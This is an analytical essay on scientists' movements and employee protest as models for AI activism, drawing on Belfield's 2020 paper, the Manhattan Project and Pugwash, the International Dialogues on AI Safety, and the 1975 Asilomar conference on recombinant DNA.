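# Scientists' movements and employee protest as models for AI activism

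## Belfield's 2020 paper and its explanation of why AI researchers have influence

People who build a technology have tried to limit its harm through scientists' movements and employee protests. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have used both since about 2013, but it remains unclear whether and how builders can restrain what they build. Three cases serve as models. After 1945, nuclear scientists relied on their authority as experts to advise governments about the weapons they had made possible, and from 1957 they met colleagues from the other side of the Cold War at the Pugwash conferences. In 1974, molecular biologists voluntarily halted some of their own work on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California set the terms for resuming it. In 2018, Google employees used their bargaining power to press the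 company until it agreed not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge tried to explain why AI researchers had won some of their contests and to predict whether they would keep winning. The six-page paper was published in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society held in New York that February. It opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, that there are too few researchers to go round and so "researchers individually have a lot of power".

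### What counts as activism

Belfield uses "activism" broadly, to cover boycotts and strikes as well as framing an issue, setting standards, talking privately with decision-makers, founding organisations and giving evidence to government inquiries. His "AI community" includes researchers, engineers, academics, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, though he concentrates on company and university laboratories in the United States and Europe. Such broad definitions make successes easier to find. For instance, he lists OpenAI among the groups that the community set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society, but it has since become one of the companies that activists try to restrain.

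Belfield's survey covers 2013 to 2019 in three parts. The part on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves, describes how researchers joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lobbied diplomats at the United Nations and collected about 4,500 signatures from colleagues for a July 2015 open letter. The part on ethics and safety covers a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which led to another open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, and the Asilomar AI Principles that followed in 2017. The part on employees covers the protests at Google and the letters against corporate work for American immigration agencies. He claims no clear success for the letters.

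The 2018 boycott of KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, is one of Belfield's smallest examples and the easiest to follow. That February, KAIST opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and Korean newspapers reported that it would develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). More than fifty researchers from 30 countries signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until the president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The letter appeared on 4 April, days before a UN meeting on such weapons. The president gave this assurance almost at once, and the signatories had ended the boycott by 9 April, as Conn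 (2018) recorded in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

It is harder to say how much they won. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, KAIST vehemently denied any intention of working on autonomous weapons, so the researchers may have extracted a promise not to do something the university had never planned. The centre also stayed open. The Taipei Times (2018) listed its intended work as command and control systems, navigation for large uncrewed undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects, which an autonomous weapon would also need. Still, the boycott secured a public commitment by threatening KAIST with a loss of foreign collaborators that would have harmed the signatories very little.

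### Influence through expertise

Part of Belfield's explanation draws on the idea of an epistemic community, which comes from the study of international relations. The political scientist Peter Haas defined it in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share beliefs about causes and principles, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They influence officials by persuasion, explaining what causes a problem the officials do not understand and what might help.

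Belfield took his conditions for successful persuasion from *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), which sorts the findings of about a dozen earlier scholars into five groups. Experts are more persuasive when an issue is uncertain and politically salient. AI met that condition in 2020, and Belfield expected it to remain complex even if the sense of crisis faded. Experts also need access to decision-makers and some idea of what other parties want. Belfield thought the AI community had both, since its members could reach senior people in companies and governments and had correctly anticipated the positions of national delegations at the weapons talks. He expected the access to last but was less sure that members would continue to anticipate other parties' positions.

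Experts' influence also depends on timing, and is greatest early in a debate, before its terms are settled, or in its technical phases. The letters and meetings of 2015 came early enough to shape later national strategies and statements of principle. Belfield expected this advantage to shrink as positions hardened and AI became tied to wider political beliefs, although each jump in capability would raise new problems on which nobody yet had a settled view.

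Belfield's score looks too generous on what Cross calls policy field coherence. Cross argues that experts persuade more easily when respected numbers exist, when their goals fit the norms of existing institutions, and when the issue involves natural systems, such as the environment, rather than social ones. Belfield writes "technical systems" where Cross has "natural systems". But an algorithm that helps decide who gets a loan or a prison sentence operates inside a social system, so AI would score worse on Cross's wording. Belfield does have numbers to point to, such as measured rates of bias and error in machine learning systems, but he concedes that campaigners against autonomous weapons will lack data on the humanitarian damage until somebody deploys the weapons.

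The remaining condition is a credible coalition that is more cohesive and surer of its aims than its rivals. Belfield judged the AI community fairly united in asking companies and governments to take the effects of AI seriously. He was doubtful about military work, where a rival network that favoured an accommodation with the armed forces might be more cohesive. Cross would give this doubt more weight, because she hypothesises, beyond the findings she collected, that relationships and socialisation inside a group matter even more to its strength than its expertise. If she is right, a divided AI community could keep its access and its data and still lose much of its influence. Overall, Belfield thought the window for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to close.

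Treating AI protest as expert persuasion presents a problem. Cross holds that an epistemic community's policy goals must follow from its knowledge, or its audience will stop deferring to it. An engineer who warns that an image classifier fails in fog is speaking as an expert, but one who says that Google should stay out of warfare is making a moral claim, on which a general or a senator need not defer. Two critics Cross discusses, James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop, argue that experts who enter politics end up bargaining like everyone else.

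### Influence through scarce labour

Bargaining is the other half of Belfield's explanation. Nearly everyone in the AI community is an employee, usually of a large company or a university. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between voice, which means trying to change an objectionable organisation, and exit, which means leaving it. Managers have more reason to listen to employees whose exit would hurt them. In *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* (2010), Dau-Schmidt and Ellis describe bargaining power more generally as a party's ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while limiting its own.

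Belfield took five economic factors from earlier work on union wage negotiations, which used them to explain which side is stronger. He applied all five to AI researchers, who mostly have no union and often argue with their employers about what the company makes.

| Factor | Why it matters in a dispute | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | What he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A firm that can stockpile its goods can sit out a strike | Favours workers: digital services need constant upkeep, and consumer firms such as Google fear bad publicity | Little change |
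| Structure of bargaining | Large unions can outlast small employers, and large employers small unions | Favours employers: few workers have a union, and non-disclosure agreements silence even former staff | Little change, unless legal aid, antitrust action or new union law helps workers |
| Technology of production | Managers and easily found replacements can keep low-skilled work going | Favours workers: a skeleton crew cannot do the research | Some weakening if firms turn from research to implementation |
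| Economic conditions | Scarce replacements and strong demand for the product make a dispute costly | Favours workers: high salaries point to a shortage | Unclear: supply will grow, but demand may too |
| Commitment to collective action | Workers may defect and cross the picket line | Fairly favourable: several employees had resigned publicly | Unclear: newcomers may not share the same outlook |

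The evidence that AI talent was scarce came mostly from pay. Estimates of the world's AI talent ran from about 22,400 people to 300,000, too wide a range to establish scarcity, but specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Belfield treats such pay as a sign of power and a source of savings that let people quit. High pay also means they lose more by quitting, unless a rival will match the offer, and under Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's definition, that loss reduces the worker's power.

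American law weakens their position further. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis point out that the statute protecting the right to organise excludes many professionals, and even employees with only slight supervisory duties. A senior engineer who runs a small team may therefore have less protection than a junior one, despite being harder to replace.

As evidence that AI workers are willing to leave their employers, Belfield cites a British survey, which he calls small-scale. In it, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The figures come from *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), a report for the think tank Doteveryone, and each is the product of two percentages. Among respondents who worked in AI, 59% had seen a decision about a technology that they felt could have bad consequences for people or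 society, and 27% of those had left as a result. Among all tech workers, the shares were 28% and 18%.

The polling firm Ipsos MORI questioned 1,010 tech workers online. Of these, 287 had seen such a decision and only 53 had left a job over one, so the AI workers who left are among those 53. The report does not give the number of respondents who worked in AI. If it was 100, the 16% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The complaints went well beyond the military and surveillance work that provoked the best-known protests, and included addictive features, poor testing and job losses.

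Miller and Coldicutt's survey also contains evidence about voice that Belfield does not use. Among AI workers who reported a concern, 93% said it had been resolved to their satisfaction. Managers may have given way readily, or most of the concerns may have been easy to fix. AI workers were also more likely than other tech workers (15% against 8%) to name a lack of interest, their own or their colleagues', as the greatest barrier to thinking about consequences. This does not fit well with the picture of an unusually committed workforce.

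### Employees as a veto player

In an appendix, Belfield tries a third idea, the veto player, which the political scientist George Tsebelis developed to compare political systems. A veto player is an actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Belfield describes a status quo in 2020 in which most of the American AI community did no research on autonomous weapons. The government and the managers of several organisations wanted to change that, but they needed employees to go along with it. Managers and officials seem to have believed that only their own agreement was necessary, and the protests showed them that they needed the employees' agreement too.

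According to Tsebelis, change is harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart and when each is internally united. Belfield found a modest number of players, a large distance between them and fairly united employees. He thought an accommodation between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon might narrow the distance, perhaps through the ethics principles the Department of Defense was then considering.

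Unlike the veto of a parliament or a president, employees' veto rests on bargaining power rather than law. They have it only while their company cannot replace them and the government cannot take the contract to another company. By refusing to work, they can keep a company out of something new, such as a weapons programme. Slowing the development of AI itself, which Grace (2022) thinks is at least worth considering in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, would mean changing what companies already do, and managers and governments can veto that change.

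### The comparison with earlier scientists, and two conditions

Belfield's paper contains little history of scientists' movements. He never mentions Pugwash or the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the "Asilomar" in his text is the 2017 AI meeting. For his nuclear comparison, he draws on the political scientist Emanuel Adler to refer briefly to the scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. He also reports other scholars' doubts that the experts on military AI are coherent enough to play a similar role. The longer comparison with nuclear scientists comes from an essay he wrote in 2022 and from other writers.

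Belfield attributes the successes of AI activism up to 2019 to a shortage of AI talent and a coherent shared culture, and argues that its future depends on both, a claim that later events can test. Growth could undermine both conditions, because a larger workforce is easier to replace and not all of its members will have spent years at the same few small conferences. But Belfield notes that university courses in AI ethics may produce more engaged recruits, and that organisations such as the Tech Workers Coalition could train and support organisers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) repeats his explanation but observes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years. Belfield made no forecast about whether the shortage or the shared culture would last. He asked for better figures on salaries, enrolment and demand for AI talent,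 and for research into whether the community was able and willing to hold together.

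## How nuclear scientists and the Pugwash conferences influenced governments

Scientists who try to influence a government through their expertise first reach a shared judgement. Some of them then gain access to officials and supply an idea or a contact that the officials lack, which the government may or may not act on. Nuclear scientists tried this several times between 1939 and 1972, with very uneven results.

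### The wartime scientists

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. After German chemists split the uranium atom, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might build a bomb, and asked him to support uranium research. Roosevelt set up a committee, which gave the physicists $6,000. He approved a full programme only in October 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible. Scientists had alerted the government to a possibility that officials could not have seen on their own. At its peak the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, took 0.4% of American GDP.

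By 1945 some of the same people wanted to restrict the weapon. In the Franck Report that June, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before attacking a city. The committee predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The government's own scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, answered that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

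In July, Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and to make the decision himself. The petition never reached him. Belfield's 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* blames the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, though the army officers who ran the project also held the petition until 1 August, five days before Hiroshima.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had already resigned in late 1944, after learning from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. He was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

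Scientists had more influence in 1939 because they were telling a government on the edge of war how to get a weapon it would want, and only they could judge whether it would work. By 1945 the weapon was nearly finished, and generals and politicians thought it was up to them to decide what to do with it. The scientists disagreed among themselves and had lost most of their bargaining power. A mass resignation in 1942 could have crippled the project, but one in July 1945 would have changed little. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion article addressed to AI developers, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. The record supports this for the years before the weapon existed.

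Access alone did not help much either. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the main scientific committee advising the government on atomic energy, and he, Fermi and James Conant opposed a crash programme for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, as did the leading physicist Hans Bethe. But Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted the weapon, and Truman sided with them in January 1950. Belfield points out that the opponents kept working on the programme after they lost.

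### Mistaken races

Belfield wrote his essay as a warning to AI researchers, and he thinks the scientists' early success was worse than their later failures. German leaders had decided against a bomb programme in June 1942. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. In his view, the American scientists were racing without a competitor and brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess, since nobody knows what the United States would have done in peacetime.

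His other example is Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst in the late 1950s at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, but a secret estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty.

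Belfield draws three lessons. First, researchers should make sure that a rival is really racing before they call for a sprint. He feared that AI researchers would one day persuade the United States to sprint against a Chinese project that did not exist. Second, they should be wary of secrecy, which hid Rotblat's reasons and the true missile count from people who might have objected. Third, they should not give up their power too easily, either by joining a project because it looks inevitable or by staying after their reason for joining has gone.

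One reader replied that this was hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and Hitler with a nuclear monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the work. This seems right, and Belfield largely agreed, having already called the scientists' decision arguably correct given what they knew. But the objection applies only to the decision to start. The build-up continued after better information arrived in 1944 and again in 1961.

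Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the other scientists at Los Alamos didn't stop. Another reader noted that Rotblat acted on information they could all have had, so they may have been too invested to stop. A third complained that Belfield had picked two cases that suited him, when American officials had also made the opposite mistake and expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. Belfield conceded that he had shown only that mistaken races happen, and it is still unclear how often they do.

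### How Pugwash worked

Rotblat spent much of the rest of his life building an organisation to make the scientists' case. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death, calling on scientists of all political persuasions to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The Canadian-born businessman Cyrus Eaton offered his lodge in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for the meeting. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, 22 scientists attended the first conference in July 1957.

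The participants attended as private individuals, but most of them advised a government or could reach people who did. Rotblat said the meetings were "never intended to be a purely academic exercise". They were an early form of unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy, in which private people from rival states talk and then report home. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) describes long walks and a lot of free time, which let Americans and Russians who could hardly meet anywhere else become friends. National groups, often based at a country's academy of science, carried the discussions back.

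Sometimes Pugwash contributed personal contacts rather than scientific expertise. In June 1967 eight scientists from France, the United States and the Soviet Union met Rotblat in Paris and worked out a proposal for halting the escalation in Vietnam. Washington and Hanoi exchanged messages through Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, and two of the French participants, who had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. Hanoi turned down the resulting offer that autumn. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense at the time, later credited these contacts with laying the foundation for the peace talks that opened in Paris in 1968.

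Christiansen and Simonen write that Pugwash helped lay the groundwork for arms agreements from the 1963 test ban to the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. That claim is hard to test, and it comes from an insider, since Christiansen takes part in Pugwash. They also call Pugwash's effect on world politics modest. Following one treaty helps show whether the scientists changed anything.

### From an argument about missile defence to the 1972 treaty

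In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. A group of American scientists and strategists argued that such defences could make a country less safe, contrary to what most people assumed. If stopping one more warhead costs the defender more than adding one costs the attacker, the attacker can cancel any defence for less than the defender paid for it, and both sides end up with more weapons and no more safety. The danger is greater in a crisis, when a country with a partial defence might strike first and rely on that defence to stop a weakened retaliation. Its rival, expecting this, might strike even earlier.

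Emanuel Adler, whose work Belfield cited in 2020, treats these people as an epistemic community and traces how their idea spread. Many belonged to a joint Harvard-MIT seminar around 1960, and several joined the Kennedy administration. McNamara came to share their view of missile defence. The idea then had to reach the Soviet government. In January 1964 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argued for it at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The Soviet participants were mostly unconvinced. Americans kept making the argument at later Pugwash meetings and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised.

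For some years neither government acted on it. In January 1967 President Johnson consulted the past and present White House science advisers, and none of them recommended a defence against Soviet missiles. That June, Johnson and McNamara pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and by McNamara's account Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. In September the Johnson administration announced a limited missile defence system anyway, officially against China.

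In July 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of the American proposal. The Soviet government changed its position and agreed to talks in June 1968. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

State interests can explain much of this without the scientists' influence. Missile defence systems, including the one around Moscow, were expensive and worked badly. The Soviet government also agreed to talks within days of a Senate vote to fund the American system, and President Nixon's supporters took this as proof that Soviet leaders wanted to stop a rival programme they might not be able to match. On this view, Nixon traded away a bargaining chip, and the physicists' arguments gave both sides a respectable reason for doing what suited them.

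The timing fits this explanation, but the content of the treaty fits it less well. Kosygin rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, and five years later his government signed a treaty based on the idea that such defence could be dangerous. Soviet officers might have worked this out alone, but Soviet scientists had been hearing the argument since 1964, and some of them advised the leadership. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that such contacts influenced Soviet policy. The scientists probably supplied the idea and made it familiar, while costs and rivalry determined when the governments acted on it. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when its leaders no longer thought that it served them.

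### The charge of Soviet influence

Critics in the West suspected that the Soviet government was influencing Pugwash. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published an analysis that treated the conferences as a channel for Soviet propaganda. There were some grounds for this suspicion, since Soviet participants needed their government's permission to travel and could not openly criticise it, while the Americans could and did criticise theirs. Eaton, who paid for the first meeting, had also accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from Moscow in 1960.

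According to the historians Kraft and Sachse, whom Christiansen and Simonen quote, Pugwash's leaders knew that the ideal of science above politics was mostly unattainable but found it useful for building trust. Soviet participants without ties to the Kremlin could not have provided a way to reach it. On missile defence, it was the Soviet side that changed its mind. Participants may still have used other meetings for propaganda, but that alone would not make the channel worthless.

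### A Pugwash for AI

In 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, and Fadi Chehadé, who once ran the body that coordinates internet addresses, called for an AI version of Pugwash. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began that October, are the closest thing to one. Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describe the five meetings held so far.

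| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Reported contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | Held just before the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials |
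| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | A group of policymakers and a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, and verifiable red lines with an international body behind them | Senior Chinese officials |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | None |

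At the latest meeting, in London, the scientists warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. In their full statement, published by Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for testing and delaying dangerous models, and to write these into law. Their focus had shifted from AI that escapes control towards AI used by criminals and terrorists. That may be shrewd, because Washington and Beijing both want to keep such people weak. Other unofficial talks have taken the same direction. NTI, an American group working on nuclear and biological threats, reported that a US-Chinese meeting in Beijing in November 2025 led to a joint statement on AI and biotechnology.

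If the dialogues have affected policy anywhere, it is probably in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025, and all three had signed statements from the dialogues. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the institute to a few worried Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and thinks international forums helped make their concern respectable at home. But its examples are the 2023 summit and a public statement on extinction risk, not the dialogues. The three men were also prominent before the dialogues started, which is presumably why the organisers invited them.

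It is hard to find even this much on the American side, though Pugwash needed listeners in both the American and Soviet governments. The organisers report two meetings with senior Chinese officials and none with American ones. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes one international meeting in 2026 where the United States sent a working-level adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

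Pugwash has now taken up AI. It was an organising partner of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, which met on 14–16 July 2026 at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo near Rome. More than 200 people took part, including 30 laureates and prize-winning organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). In *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the assembly asked for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems. It also asked that no organisation begin fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it, and called on governments and companies to make a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" possible.

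The participants closed their declaration with a line from Russell and Einstein, and the event was closer to the 1955 manifesto than to the conferences that followed it. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists public awareness as one of the event's purposes. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thought the event's practical value would depend on what came next. More appeals followed, including one in October in which hundreds of researchers asked for an international body for AI safety, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). AI scientists have found it easier to agree on a text than to find officials who will negotiate over one.

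### Experts who work for rival companies

The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons discussed at Pugwash. Once both accepted an argument about missile defence, they could act on it by treaty without any private firm's consent. AI researchers, by contrast, often work for companies with competitors at home and abroad. If a researcher at Anthropic persuades one at Google DeepMind, both still have to persuade their employers, and if those two companies agreed to slow down, they would still worry about the others. Competition law might also hinder such an agreement. Employees of these companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that no company or country can easily slow down alone.

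Money also affects how far officials should trust scientists' advice. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* contrasts the Manhattan Project, where many scientists thought they had to succeed or die, with an AI industry driven by investment. Nuclear physicists had careers and laboratory budgets to protect, but they did not own equity in what they built. When an AI company's scientist asks for regulation or warns against it, officials have to consider who would profit.

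Keeping the companies out also has a drawback, because their staff know things about unreleased models that professors and officials do not. The body that runs the International Dialogues takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Its published signatories include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and one researcher from Anthropic, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Experts from all three American companies attended the Rome assembly, but their attendance did not commit the companies to anything.

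In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is weak at least on verification. Missile defence needs large radars and launch sites, so each side could use satellites to check the other's compliance with the 1972 treaty. For AI, Belfield suggests watching for large computing centres and for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Those signs might reveal a secret push to develop AI quickly, but they would not show an inspector what was being trained at a known data centre.

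## How scientists restrained their own research: Asilomar in 1975 and its AI successors

The scientists at Pugwash had to persuade governments, because governments owned the weapons, but the molecular biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s ran the experiments themselves and could start by halting their own work.

### From one experiment to a general halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He might then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. That June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might spread cancer if SV40 could cause it in people. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the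 step with *E. coli* that autumn, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules for this work.

Berg had restricted only his own laboratory's work. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer were using an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut the same way. They combined two sets of genes for antibiotic resistance and put them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the method at a conference in June, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

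His committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in July 1974. The committee asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first would give a strain of bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that it did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself independently, such as plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The committee asked only that scientists weigh experiments with other animal DNA carefully. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories admitted that they had few data and were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk.

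A biologist could tell whether to postpone a planned experiment by comparing it with those two descriptions. The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had as much to lose from a delay as anyone. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally observed" presumably means no breach came to light.

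### Four days in February

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. Berg had chosen the guests. Fredrickson counted about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries, though other accounts put attendance nearer 140. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they filed nothing until the end. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alexander Capron, one of a few lawyers present, recalled that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but most participants were more excited about the experiments they could now do.

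The scientists did not agree easily. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening, lawyers described what courts might do to a laboratory whose organisms hurt somebody, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. After that, the scientists were keener to settle the rules themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and at lunchtime on the last day Berg called for a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen complained that he had not seen the final wording.

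The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and his colleagues expected those estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and to improve with experience.

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
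| Low risk | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | DNA from a frog or an insect, in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate risk | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure than outside, weakened bacteria | DNA from animal viruses or mammals |
| High risk | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Extra drug resistance for the more virulent human pathogens |
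| Deferred | None adequate in 1975 | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, large cultures that could make harmful products |

Under these rules, an experiment that put SV40 DNA into *E. coli* would normally have needed moderate containment, both physical and biological. Physical containment means barriers around the organism, such as gloves, cabinets and a room where air flows in rather than out. Biological containment means using a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For one grade of weakened strain, the NIH later required that on average only one bacterium in 100 million survive outside. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave about ten alive, and a ten-litre spill about 100,000. Neither kind of containment was enough alone, and the authors wanted stricter precautions for large cultures.

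Biological containment also helped the meeting to agree, because it would let researchers do some of the forbidden experiments once they had built safer organisms. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed the idea on the second day, and one group stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

### Why the halt held

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The NIH released full guidelines on 23 June 1976 (NIH, 1976). The government notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* records that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. The guidelines were not law, and according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first version bound only NIH-supported research. Other federal agencies later adopted the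 same rules, and each could enforce them on the researchers it funded.

That was enough because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the work. The field was also tiny. Only a handful of laboratories in the world could do these experiments in 1975, as Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. There was little commercial money in the field, though more than most participants knew. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' restraint would have looked like a way of getting rich.

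The NIH's power as a funder explains scientists' restraint in the years after the conference better than it explains the halt, which held for seven months before the NIH had any rules to enforce. It probably mattered more in those months that the delay was short and that the 1974 letter had already named the meeting that could end it, so biologists could see when they might return to work.

Asilomar was an easy test of self-restraint, though. Within a few years experience showed the dangers were minimal, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. Nobody knows whether the biologists would have kept to a halt that lasted five years, or one that a rich company badly wanted to end.

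### Who defined the problem

On the third day of the conference, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The writers, some of whom were molecular biologists, argued that their profession could not regulate recombinant DNA research wisely by itself. They wanted the halt on the research to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

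Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained the same year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings. Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetic engineering, quotes him. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Its organisers had asked whether a laboratory could do an experiment safely, which was a question for biologists, but biologists had no special authority on whether anyone should do it.

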